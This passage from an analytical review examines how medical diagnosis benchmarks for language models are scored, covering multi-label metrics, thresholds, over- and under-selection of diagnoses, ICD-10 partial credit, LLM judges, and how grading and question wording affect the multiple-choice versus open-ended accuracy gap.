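| Both correct, one wrong | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1 |
| One correct | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Both correct, three wrong | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 1 |
| One correct, one wrong | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1 |
| All ten | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 1 |

Exact match gives the last five selections the same failing score, while "any hit" gives all six full credit. F1 scores the model that found only Graves' disease higher than the one that found both diagnoses but added three wrong ones. A doctor might well disagree with that ranking, since the second model also caught the irregular heartbeat.

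When there are many patients, the evaluator also has to choose how to average. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) describes three versions of F1. Micro F1 pools every decision about every patient, so common diseases dominate it. Macro F1 averages a separate score for each disease, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one. The third version averages a separate score for each patient.

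### Why short lists reward selecting everything

If $m$ of the $K$ candidates are correct, a model that selects them all has a precision of $m/K$ and a label recall of 1, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{K+m}.$$

When two answers are correct, selecting every candidate would give an F1 of 0.67 with four candidates, 0.33 with ten, and less than 0.03 with 148. Selecting all four therefore gives the same F1 as selecting one correct diagnosis and nothing else, and it scores 100% on "any hit".

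Selecting every candidate also scores higher than picking the correct number at random. If two of ten candidates are correct, picking two at random gives an expected F1 of 0.20, while selecting all ten gives 0.33. An F1 score from a short list therefore needs to be reported with the score for selecting every candidate, just as single-answer accuracy needs to be reported with the score for blind guessing.

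*MentalBench* (2026), a test of psychiatric diagnosis, includes 6,525 invented cases in which two of the four options are correct. In these cases, the patient's symptoms fit two disorders, and the description omits the evidence that would separate them. Another 13,050 cases include that evidence, so only one disorder is correct. A model that always selected the two most plausible disorders could get a perfect score on the first group, but on the second it would get an F1 of 0.67 and an exact match of zero. Comparing the two groups tests whether the number of diagnoses a model selects depends on the evidence.

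### From probabilities to a selection

With one correct answer, a program can take the candidate with the highest probability, whether that probability is 0.9 or 0.3. With several correct answers, the program needs a threshold and selects every candidate whose probability reaches it. Calibration then matters because the selection depends on the size of each probability. If a model is calibrated, about 30% of the candidates it gives a probability of 0.3 are correct. Its probabilities for one patient add up to the expected number of correct diagnoses, which is two if they are 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

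An evaluator can therefore tell why a program selects too many diagnoses. If the probabilities add up to four on average but patients have two diagnoses each, the model is overconfident. If they add up to two but the program selects four diagnoses, the cause is the threshold.

A low threshold can be the right choice for maximizing F1. Lipton and colleagues proved that, for calibrated probabilities, the best threshold is half the highest F1 the model can achieve, so it never exceeds 0.5 and falls as the task gets harder. If the model has no information, it is best to select every candidate.

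The table applies this to two invented lists, with F1 calculated from expected totals over many such patients.

| | 4 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | five at 0.3, five at 0.1 |
| Expected number correct | 2 | 2 |
| Best selection for F1 | the two at 0.9 | the five at 0.3 |
| Best F1 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Best threshold | 0.45 | 0.21 |

On the longer list, a perfectly calibrated model should select five diagnoses even though it expects only two to be correct. If the evaluator had set the threshold at 0.45 on the short list and kept it, the model would select nothing from the longer list and score zero. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) describes the usual way to set a threshold, which is to find the one that gives the best score on the training data and then keep it.

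The best selection also depends on the scoring rule. If the candidates are independent of one another, a program maximises exact match by selecting only those more likely right than wrong. No candidate on the longer list meets that condition, so the program should select none. Under the other rule it should select five, even though the probabilities the model assigns to the diagnoses are the same.

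Neither threshold is based on how much each kind of mistake harms the patient. If missing a diagnosis is nine times as harmful as adding a wrong one, the threshold should be 0.1 for every patient. The F1 threshold depends on how well the model does on the rest of the test. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a candidate with a probability of 0.1, which the best F1 rule selects if it is the most probable in its batch but rejects if the others are all at 0.5. They also warn that maximising macro F1 can lead a program to assign a rare label very often when it has no useful information about that label. A diagnostic system could then suggest a rare disease for almost every patient.

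#### Probabilities that must add up to one

Many evaluators take a model's probabilities from the option letters. These probabilities sum to one across the options, so they can't be treated as separate probabilities for each diagnosis. Suppose a model gives each correct answer nine times the weight of a distractor. With four options and two correct, each correct answer gets 0.45 and each distractor 0.05, so a threshold of 0.25 separates them perfectly. With ten candidates and five correct, each correct answer gets only 0.18, and with 40 candidates and two correct, each gets 0.16, so the same threshold selects nothing in either case. The model distinguishes right from wrong equally well in all three cases, but a fixed threshold can make it appear to fail when the list is longer or has more correct answers.

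Asking the model how confident it is avoids the shared total, but the calibration of stated confidence also differs between formats. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) tested six models on 4,326 factual questions with one correct answer each and measured expected calibration error, the average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy. For GPT-4o, this error fell from 0.450 in the open-ended format to 0.037 with four options, while accuracy rose from 35% to 73%. The options probably did little to improve the model's confidence estimates. For all six models, calibration error fell by about as much as accuracy rose (within six points), as it would if the models had stayed equally confident but been right more often.

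### Selecting one label at a time

A language model normally writes its selection as a list and may never form a separate probability for each candidate. In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) examined this in two sizes of Llama 3, using non-medical tasks that included tagging tweets with emotions and tracking which objects are in which box. At each step, they recorded how the model divided its probability among the labels.

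In the larger and further-trained models, one label usually took nearly all the probability, leaving almost none for the others, including labels the model went on to write next. After the model had written that label, the probability of another jumped to nearly 1. The second most probable label at the first step was often not the one chosen next (48–69% of the time on the tweets, depending on the model), and in those cases the model usually never chose it. A threshold on the first step's probabilities would therefore often select different labels from the ones the model writes.

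The probabilities also gave little sign of when the model would stop, since they looked much the same before the last label as before an earlier one. The examples in the prompt clearly affected how many labels the models gave, because models gave several labels about as often as the examples did. Ma and colleagues suggest that training has mostly used single-label formats. If that is right, a few worked examples with several diagnoses could change how many a model selects without adding to its medical knowledge.

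A linear probe on the 70-billion-parameter model's activations predicted one set of emotion labels better than the model's written answers did, with an F1 of 0.56 against 0.39. As with the earlier probes, some of this advantage may come from learning how common each label is.

### Too few answers on SATA-Bench

In the largest test of "select all that apply" questions, models mostly chose too few options. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,604 questions on reading comprehension, news, events, toxic language, law and biomedicine. Each question has between 3 and about 15 options, and on average three or four are correct. The biomedical questions ask for the topics of a text, not for a patient's diagnoses. For most question types, the researchers drew the wrong options at random from the other labels. They told the models in the prompt that at least two options were correct.

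| Model | Precision | Label recall | Exact match | Selected minus correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.5% | 81.2% | 41.8% | −0.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.5% | 85.7% | 40.5% | −0.04 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 80.3% | 85.1% | 35.9% | +0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.6% | 60.6% | 17.9% | −1.12 |
| People without expertise | 60.6% | 54.4% | 17.9% | −0.60 |

o3 had the highest exact-match score, at 41.8%. Only two of the 27 models selected too many options on average, and models fell further short as the number of correct answers grew. A model could be close to the correct number on average and still often select too many or too few options. GPT-4.1 was only 0.04 below the correct number on average because its excesses and shortfalls almost cancelled out, but it selected the right number on just 46% of questions and was typically off by 0.85.

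To test how much of the error came from choosing the wrong number of options, Xu and colleagues told three models how many were correct. Their average exact match rose by 21 points, from 33% to 54%. Telling them only the average number of correct options per question lowered it to 27%. The 21-point gain is larger than the effect of poor counting alone, because knowing the true number would help any model that was unsure. If two of ten options are correct, for example, knowing this reduces the possible selections of two or more options from 1,013 to 45. The models still got 46% of questions wrong when they knew how many options to choose, so they often misjudged the options themselves.

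For seven smaller models, the researchers used the probabilities of the option letters instead of written answers. They set one threshold per model on 100 held-out questions and applied it to lists of every length. All seven models selected too few options, by 0.9 to 2.4 on average. This is probably partly because the options share a fixed total probability, so a threshold suited to two correct answers is too high for five. Xu and colleagues also note that the probabilities drop to almost nothing after the first few options, which makes a reliable threshold hard to find.

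They then asked the same models a separate yes-or-no question about each option.

| Model | Method | Precision | Label recall | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 7B | Letters and threshold | 87.3% | 35.7% | 3.0% |
| | Yes or no | 78.4% | 72.4% | 25.5% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | Letters and threshold | 78.0% | 30.8% | 2.1% |
| | Yes or no | 51.1% | 81.6% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | Letters and threshold | 72.2% | 45.8% | 8.9% |
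| | Yes or no | 40.3% | 89.5% | 0.1% |

The last two models went from choosing far too few options to choosing far too many on the same questions. Whether a model over-selects or under-selects can therefore depend on how the evaluator extracts its answer. Judging candidates separately reduced accuracy only slightly in the study by Du and colleagues, but in that study a program kept only the candidate with the highest "yes" probability. Here every "yes" counted, so a model that tended to answer "yes" selected nearly every option.

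Xu and colleagues got better results by having the model choose repeatedly. The model picks the best option, the program removes it from the list, and the model picks again. After the first pick, the list also includes "None of the above", and the process ends when the model chooses that or when its confidence crosses a set level. This method gave the highest exact match for all seven models, including 29.3% for Phi-3. It suits the habit Ma and colleagues observed, because the model has to find only one label at a time.

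### Adding wrong codes for every correct one

Longer lists make it harder to decide how many candidates to select. *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that assigns billing codes to hospital notes and tests two of its steps on lists of controlled length. Each list contained all the correct codes for a note and, for each correct code, a fixed number of other codes with the most similar descriptions. One step chose among mutually exclusive codes, while the other had to produce the full set of codes for the note and therefore decide how many to give.

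Both steps got worse as the researchers added wrong codes, and the step that produced the full set got worse faster. Motzfeldt and colleagues attribute this to the added burden of deciding how many codes to output. The two steps also had different instructions and reference material, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of correct answers.

Some of the decline comes from using micro F1 as the measure. If a list has $k$ wrong codes for every correct one, selecting everything scores $2/(k+2)$, which is 0.67 when $k=1$ and 0.18 when $k=9$. A model that selects too many codes will therefore score lower as the list grows, even if its judgement of each code hasn't changed.

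In the complete system, the final step raised precision from 34% to 40% and kept label recall at 47%, so it removed wrong codes without a net loss of correct ones. The system's micro F1 was 0.43, but it predicted the exact set of codes for only 2% of notes.

### Too many diagnoses in the emergency department

In *EarlyDx*, models diagnose emergency patients without a list of candidates, and they write too many diagnoses, the opposite of what SATA-Bench found. The hospital recorded an average of 1.43 diagnoses per visit, while models without special training wrote between 1.76 and 6. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.78, so even if it had found every recorded diagnosis, its precision could not have exceeded $1.43/5.78$, or about 25%.

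Dividing label recall by precision gives the number of diagnoses selected for each correct one, provided that both figures pool all patients:

$$\frac{t/(t+u)}{t/(t+f)} = \frac{t+f}{t+u}.$$

This lets us compare the direction of errors across studies that don't report counts. The SATA-Bench figures below are approximate because they average over questions.

| Study and model | Precision | Label recall | Selected per correct answer |
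|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-Bench, Llama 3.1 70B | 90% | 61% | 0.7 |
| SATA-Bench, GPT-4.1 | 86% | 86% | 1.0 |
| *Code Like Humans*, largest open model | 40% | 47% | 1.2 |
| *EarlyDx*, GPT-5.5 | 27% | 77% | 2.9 |
| *EarlyDx*, Claude Opus 4.8 | 17% | 83% | 4.9 |
| *EarlyDx*, small model trained on the task | 48% | 54% | 1.1 |

The models and tasks differ too much to compare the models fairly. A tendency to give a moderate number of answers whatever the case could explain both extremes, since models would then give too many answers when one or two are correct and too few when five are. Consistent with this, the SATA-Bench shortfall grows with the number of correct answers.

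The *EarlyDx* answer key also makes models look worse than they are. It contains the diagnoses that the hospital billed for, so a possibility that doctors considered and ruled out counts as a mistake, even though listing possibilities to exclude is part of good emergency care. A clinician who worked from the same records listed 2.58 diagnoses per visit, well above the recorded number, with a precision of only 20%.

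Showing the models five worked examples with short answers cut GPT-5.5's lists from an average of 3.43 diagnoses to 2.21 and Claude's from 5.78 to 2.76. On diagnoses that the record clearly supports, Claude's F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.40. GPT-5.5's F1 stayed at 0.40 because its precision rose only from 27% to 30% while its label recall fell from 77% to 59%. The small model trained on the task wrote about 1.2 diagnoses per visit and had an F1 of 0.51. It matched the hospital's whole list in roughly a third of visits, while every model without such training did so in fewer than 4%.

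That advantage depends on how many diagnoses a model may give. When *EarlyDx* counted only each model's first diagnosis, the trained model found 51% of the supported diagnoses. With up to five allowed, the trained model found only 54%, while GPT-5.5 found 77% and Claude found 81%.

The trade-off is clearest for six emergencies, including heart attack, sepsis and stroke. The clinician caught 78% of them, and 44% of the clinician's warnings were right. Claude caught 85%, but only about a quarter of its warnings were right. The trained model had the highest precision, with 78% of its warnings right, but it missed nearly half of the emergencies. It also had the highest F1 of any system on the main test, so choosing a system by F1 would mean accepting those misses.

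### Patients with up to four conditions

Models can also add wrong diagnoses and miss correct ones for the same patient. Kesmen and colleagues created artificial patients with one to four conditions, making 200 patients for each number of conditions from each of two medical sources. They showed six models the list of possible conditions and tested them in two ways, either letting the model read the full record or having it question a simulated patient.

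No model identified the exact set of conditions in more than 10% of the conversations. As the number of conditions rose, models more often named at least one of them, but exact matches fell almost to zero. Under "any hit" scoring, patients with four conditions would therefore appear easiest to diagnose. The models listed more diagnoses for patients with more conditions, but the number of correct ones rose much more slowly. They also added wrong diagnoses for patients with only one condition.

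Exact match would fall in this way even if extra conditions didn't confuse the model. A model that handles a single condition perfectly 30% of the time, and treats each condition independently, should get two right 9% of the time and three right about 3%. The table compares this prediction with the results from full records in one of the two sources.

| Conditions | GPT-5.6, exact match | Predicted | Gemini-3.8-Flash, exact match | Predicted |
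|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | – | 76% | – |
| 2 | 10% | 9% | 23% | 58% |
| 3 | 4% | 3% | 4% | 44% |
| 4 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 33% |

GPT-5.6's decline is about what we would expect from multiplying its chances of identifying each condition, so it isn't evidence that combinations are especially hard for it. Gemini's decline is far steeper, so combined conditions do seem to cause it extra difficulty. It may stop after finding one condition, or it may struggle to separate overlapping symptoms.

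Telling the models the true number of conditions did not close the gap, whereas it produced a large gain on SATA-Bench. The records contained enough information, since a simple statistical program recovered 79–99% of the complete sets from this source, although such a program can learn patterns specific to artificial cases. In the conversations, GPT-5.6 tended to keep asking about the diagnosis that the opening symptoms suggested. It found a second condition mainly when a symptom already mentioned pointed to it, and further questioning mostly added wrong diagnoses.

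Two other medical studies offer limited evidence on whether models choose too many or too few labels. In *SUP-MIMIC* (2026), nearly all models identified healthy cases correctly more often than diseased ones, which suggests they tend to give too few diagnoses. In *When PCOS Meets Eating Disorders* (2026), which labelled posts for several overlapping problems, three small models showed no overall tendency either way. The number of labels they gave correlated with the true number at 0.73–0.78, but only 24 posts had two or more. A model that always gave one label too many would also have a correlation of 1, so correlation alone can't rule out a constant error.

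### The 80% failure rate in differential diagnosis

In April 2026, TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* reported that models failed to provide an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The figure comes from *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The questions were select-all-that-apply. Medical students matched each model's free-text reply to the listed options and gave full credit only if the reply included every correct option and no wrong one.

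Under this rule, a reply that omits one of five plausible diagnoses counts as a failure, as does one that is wrong throughout. Failure rates on differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%, and HealthDay (2026) reported rates above 80% for every model. If a model judged each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently, it would get all ten right on $0.85^{10}$, or about 20%, of questions and fail the other 80%.

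The study's results depend heavily on how answers are scored. Overall accuracy across all question types was between 81% and 90%. After adjustment for other factors, accuracy was about 21 points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis. The failure rates HealthDay gives for these tasks, above 80% and below 40%, differ by more than 40 points. The accuracy scoring must therefore be more lenient than the scoring behind the failure rates.

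Differential diagnosis had the lowest accuracy of the five question types on the lenient measure too, so scoring doesn't fully explain the poor results. But a differential usually has more correct answers than a final diagnosis, which gives a model more chances to lose full credit. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on a single answer. The failure rate can't establish this, because a model that listed every correct diagnosis and one wrong one would also fail.

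Separate figures for missed and added diagnoses would settle the question. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (Le Bronnec and Yokota, 2026) scores differentials this way on 302 published hospital cases. Each model may list up to seven diagnoses, and the benchmark reports the share of the model's diagnoses that appear in an expert's differential and the share of the expert's differential that the model found.

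## How much of the gap comes from grading and question wording

A program can check an option letter against a key without error, but an open-ended score also depends on whether the question still makes sense without its options and on which free-text answers the grader accepts. The gap between formats looks larger than it is if graders reject correct answers, and smaller if they accept wrong ones. Both errors occur, so grading doesn't necessarily make open-ended scores too low.

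### Questions that need their options

One of the MedMCQA questions in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test is "Which of the following is a tool used in gene editing?" The answer key is "CRISPR", and GPT-OSS 20B was marked correct for "CRISPR-Cas9". Without the options, "TALENs" and "zinc-finger nucleases" are equally good answers, because biologists edit genes with those too, but a judge that compares them with the key will mark them wrong. Nananukul and Kejriwal asked all 2,576 questions without their options and filtered none out, so questions like this one can lower the models' scores.

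Other researchers filter and reword the questions first. In *C-MIG*, Miao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small models to search the medical literature before making a diagnosis, and needed open-ended questions to test them. They had GPT-5.2 sort 3,661 MedQA questions. It kept the 787 whose answer is a disease. It dropped 1,743 whose answer is something else a search could find, such as an anatomical structure or a physical sign, and 1,131 on subjects such as drug doses and biochemistry. In MedXpertQA, a collection of expert-level questions, it marked 500 of 2,450 for removal because their answers were descriptive sentences instead of short medical terms. The 505 MedXpertQA questions used for testing did not go through this filter.

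GPT-5.2 then rephrased the questions without changing the clinical details. For example, "Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?" became "What is the most likely diagnosis?" Rephrasing fixes the grammar, but a question like "What is a tool used in gene editing?" still has many correct answers. The filtering matters more, because examiners usually write a diagnostic case with one best answer in mind. However, they only have to make sure that the key is better than the other listed options, which is easier than ruling out every other disease.

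Comparing two studies gives a rough estimate of how much the choice of questions matters. Fang and colleagues used only diagnostic questions, and their format gap was smaller than Nananukul and Kejriwal's by 21.5 points on MedMCQA, 10.8 on MedQA and 4.6 on MedBullets. If the differences on MedQA and MedBullets come from the studies' different models and grading, then between 11 and 17 points of Nananukul and Kejriwal's MedMCQA gap come from the non-diagnostic questions that Fang and colleagues left out. Bad wording does not account for all of this, since an isolated fact about a molar may be harder to recall than a common diagnosis.

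Faulty answer keys hardly affect the gap. Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 612 questions, and a second reviewer, told to defend the published key, re-examined every complaint and upheld 125. These included 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve models had missed in multiple-choice format. Removing the 125 questions raised every model's multiple-choice accuracy by two to three points, but a wrong key lowers scores in both formats. The gap can't be above zero on a question that every model misses in multiple-choice format, so removing such questions would, if anything, widen the average gap.

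### The right disease at the wrong level of detail

A free-text answer can name the right disease but be broader or narrower than the answer key. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 40 rare diseases that orthopaedic surgeons may encounter, with one case for each. Two doctors marked each model's main diagnosis without knowing which model had written it. They accepted other names for the same disease but not broader or narrower ones. "Dystonia" would not count for "primary hereditary dystonia", and "hereditary spinocerebellar ataxia" would not count for "spinocerebellar ataxia", although doctors normally use the shorter name for hereditary diseases. Li and colleagues made two exceptions, both for cases where the official name of the disease differed from the description they had used to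 write the case.

Three of the four models still got 36 of the 40 cases right, so the strict rule can't have lowered any of their scores by more than four cases, or 10 percentage points. It could have lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's score by more, because that model missed 13 cases.

Exact matching, one of Miao and colleagues' two measures, is much stricter. An answer counts as correct only if it is identical to the key apart from capital letters and punctuation. GPT-5.2 got 12% of 200 diagnostic MedQA questions right by this measure. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from the same company, got 75% on a different sample of MedQA cases when Fang and colleagues used a judge that allowed for synonyms. A format gap calculated from exact matches would mostly reflect differences in wording.

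#### Credit for near misses

Two groups give partial credit using ICD-10, which arranges diseases in a tree with four levels: chapter, section, category and subcategory. For example, Graves' disease is a subcategory of thyrotoxicosis, a category in the section on thyroid disorders, which is in the chapter on hormonal and metabolic diseases.

Miao and colleagues' second measure counts the steps $d$ through the tree from the model's answer to the correct one and gives a score of

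$$\max(0,\ 1 - 0.2d).$$

If "hyperthyroidism" is treated as the category above Graves' disease, it is one step away and scores 0.8. Subacute thyroiditis is four steps away (two up to the thyroid section and two down) and scores 0.2.

*H-DDx* instead expands each diagnosis to include all the levels above it, then calculates F1 on the expanded sets. Graves' disease becomes a set of four entries. "Hyperthyroidism" becomes a set of three, all of which are also in the Graves' disease set, so its precision is 1, its recall is 3/4 and its F1 is 0.86. The table applies all three rules to the thyroid patient, assuming that both groups use the same four levels and match every name to the right code.

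| Model's answer | Exact match | Steps through the tree | Shared levels (*H-DDx*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graves' disease | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Basedow's disease | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hyperthyroidism | 0 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| Subacute thyroiditis | 0 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Panic disorder | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grading with the ICD-10 tree gives the synonym full credit and the vague answer most of the credit, as it should. But it also gives up to half a mark for subacute thyroiditis, a wrong diagnosis. This mistake would matter to the patient, because the drugs that slow an overactive thyroid treat Graves' disease but don't help in subacute thyroiditis. Phaeochromocytoma scores zero because ICD-10 classifies it as a tumour, even though it resembles Graves' disease closely enough for an examiner to use it as a distractor.

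In *H-DDx*, 22 models each listed five diagnoses for 730 invented patients. Scores were about 60% at the top of the tree (the chapter) and 10–20% at the bottom (the subcategory), so the models often had the right area of medicine but the wrong disease. MediPhi, a small medical model, came 20th when a judge checked whether the correct diagnosis was on the list, but second under the hierarchical score. For one patient with bronchiectasis (permanently widened airways), GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis and scored 0.21, while MediPhi left it out and scored 0.57. MediPhi's score didn't come only from near misses, because its list included bronchitis and tuberculosis, which were on the reference list of plausible diagnoses for that patient. Still, the hierarchical score can be higher for a list without the correct diagnosis, so it isn't a corrected version of accuracy, and subtracting it from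 multiple-choice accuracy would not give a format gap.

Matching answers to codes also adds errors. The method in *H-DDx* chose the same code as clinicians for 94 of 101 diagnoses. In Miao and colleagues' results on MedXpertQA, the medical model Baichuan-M3 scored 7.7% by exact match but only 5.9% with partial credit. An exact match should always earn full credit, so the matching program must have failed to give it for nearly a quarter of the exact matches, and possibly more.

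### Checking the judges

The two large medical comparisons both used an LLM judge but gave it different information. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave Claude Sonnet 5 the question, the text of the correct option and the model's answer, so a good answer that differed from the correct option would be marked wrong. Fang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini match the answer to the list of options without telling it which one was correct, which may have led it to choose the nearest option even when none fit well.

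#### A judge that saw only the key

An expert, a veterinarian, reviewed 50 of Claude's verdicts, 25 acceptances and 25 rejections, and agreed with 49. The other was borderline because the tested model had referred to "DNA damage" in general, while the answer key specified breaks in double-stranded DNA. The expert saw each verdict and Claude's reason for it before rating them, which makes agreement more likely.

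The sample is also small, with only 25 rejections. None was found to be a mistake, but the true rate of wrongful rejection could still be as high as 11%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Since the judge rejected 49% of all answers, wrongful rejections could account for up to 5.5 points of the 31-point gap.

In another of Nananukul and Kejriwal's checks, the judge accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the correct option word for word and rejected all 482 that repeated a distractor. This leaves more room for doubt than it seems to, because the word-for-word matches were about 25% of the accepted answers but only 3% of the rejected ones. If models word their wrong answers much as they word their right ones, about one rejected answer in eight was a distractor from the exam. An examiner had ruled those out but may never have considered the other seven, which the judge rejected because they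 didn't match the key. Most of these are probably wrong, but some will be like "TALENs".

#### A judge that saw every option

Fang and colleagues first compared each answer with the options by text similarity and sent only the unresolved ones to GPT-5-mini. Average open-ended accuracy was 57.0% with this judge, but would have been 35.0% with text matching alone. For the same answers, the format gap was therefore 20 points with the judge and 42 points without it.

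Two resident physicians then reviewed 70 of the diagnoses that the judge had scored, without seeing its decisions. They chose the same option as the judge in 80.7% of their ratings, and agreed with each other on 84.6% of the diagnoses. Almost all of their disagreements with the judge were over matches it had accepted. The residents confirmed only 68.7% of those matches, but found a valid match in just 1 of 68 ratings of answers it had rejected. In most of the unconfirmed matches, the model had named something close to the reference answer, such as a narrower form of the same disease or a related condition.

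If the sample represents all the answers that the judge decided, its 22-point contribution was too generous by about 7 points. Correcting for both kinds of mistake gives an open-ended accuracy of roughly

$$57.0 - 0.313 \times 22.0 + 0.015 \times 43.0 \approx 50.7\%,$$

and a format gap of about 26 points. This rests on only 35 accepted answers, so the correction could easily be 3 points larger or smaller. Some would also dispute its direction, because a doctor might well accept a more specific form of the reference answer.

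The instructions may also have made this gap too small. The models could briefly explain their reasoning before answering without options, but had to return only an answer and a confidence figure when given options. If explaining their reasoning helped, the open-ended format had an advantage unrelated to the options.

#### Three judges on the same answers

The format gap also appears when grading is much less open to dispute. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search on facts from same-day BBC reports, such as a date, a place or the number of people transferred between prisons. In a one-day check, the chatbots answered 850 items both with five options and in free text. They got 86.9% right with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% right in free text, depending on which of three judges from different companies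 graded the answers. The judges all agreed on 805 of the 850 free-text answers, and each judge's scores ranked the chatbots in the same order as the multiple-choice scores did.

Changing the judge moved the gap by less than one point out of about 16. Blind guessing among five options would explain only about 6 of those points. The judges could all make the same mistakes, since they compared the answers with the same reference, but this is less likely with dates and numbers, which have few synonyms and no broader or narrower forms that a judge might accept. The choice of judge probably matters more in medicine.

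#### Grading the same answers twice

A judge may also grade the same answer differently the second time. When Fang and colleagues rescored 6,102 unchanged conversations, in which models gave a diagnosis before and after hearing someone else's opinion, about 3% of the verdicts changed at each stage. The changes mostly cancelled out, and no group's accuracy moved by more than 0.8 points. Inconsistency of this size makes individual verdicts unreliable but has little effect on an average over a thousand cases. A judge that is consistently too generous or too strict distorts measured accuracy far more, and regrading with the same judge won't reveal the bias.

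### Answer matching as a replacement

Chandak and colleagues propose replacing multiple choice with answer matching. The model answers without seeing options, and a second language model checks whether the response means the same as a reference answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal's open-ended test is an example of this method.

Chandak and colleagues checked this method by having people grade free-text answers to exam questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Recent language models given the reference answer, including small ones, agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another. Multiple-choice results and the verdicts of a judge without a reference answer agreed much less well with the human grades. The reference answer evidently makes the method work, because recognising that two phrases mean the same thing is easier than knowing the answer.

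It also sets the method's main limit. In the earlier notation, a response $R$ is right if it belongs to $A_Q$, the set of all correct answers to the question. Answer matching checks whether $R$ belongs to $M(a)$, the set of responses that mean the same as the reference answer $a$. Every member of $M(a)$ is correct, but the two sets are equal only if all the correct answers mean the same thing. This holds for the thyroid patient, where every correct answer is a name for Graves' disease. The gene-editing question has correct answers with different meanings, so even a perfect matcher would reject some of them and give too low a score. The remedy is to drop such questions or supply several reference answers.

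It is also harder in medicine than in most exam subjects to say whether two answers mean the same thing. A matcher needs a rule for when to accept a broad answer such as "hyperthyroidism", but whether that answer is specific enough depends on what the doctor has to decide next. The two residents in Fang and colleagues' study disagreed on about 15% of the diagnoses they reviewed, so a judge can't be expected to agree with every doctor. A question that states how specific the answer must be ("name the cause of the excess thyroid hormone") would avoid some of these disputes without revealing any candidates.

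### How far the gap could move

The table combines these corrections for Nananukul and Kejriwal's twelve models and Fang and colleagues' seven. Each row changes only what it states.

| Correction | Format gap (points) |
|---|---|
| **Twelve models, as measured** | 31 |
| Leave out MedMCQA, which has the most isolated facts | 29 |
| Reduce the MedMCQA gap to the 14 points found on diagnostic questions alone | 23 |
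| Give a mark to 11% of rejected answers | 26 |
| Apply the last two together | 17 |
| **Seven models, as measured** | 20 |
| Apply the residents' view of the judge's verdicts | 26 |

The 17-point figure is close to the most that these corrections could remove. It assumes that the choice of questions explains the whole difference between the two MedMCQA results, and that the judge wrongly rejected as many answers as is consistent with the expert's review. On those assumptions, grading and wording would account for nearly half of the measured gap. Open-ended accuracy would be about 65%, and blind guessing among four options would explain about half of the remaining 17 points.

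The corrections for the seven models go in the opposite direction. The studies' original results differ by 11 points, probably in part because one judge was stricter. A gap of 20 to 29 points would fit both sets of results, though the models and questions differ between the studies.

Nobody appears to have measured the effect of wording directly by testing the same models on the same medical questions as originally written, reworded, and with the option-dependent ones removed. The larger uncertainty is about the rejected answers. The expert and the residents judged whether an answer matched a listed option, not whether it was acceptable for that patient. Settling this would require doctors to review several hundred rejected answers, reading each case without seeing the key, and count how many resemble "TALENs", how many resemble "hyperthyroidism", and how many are simply wrong.
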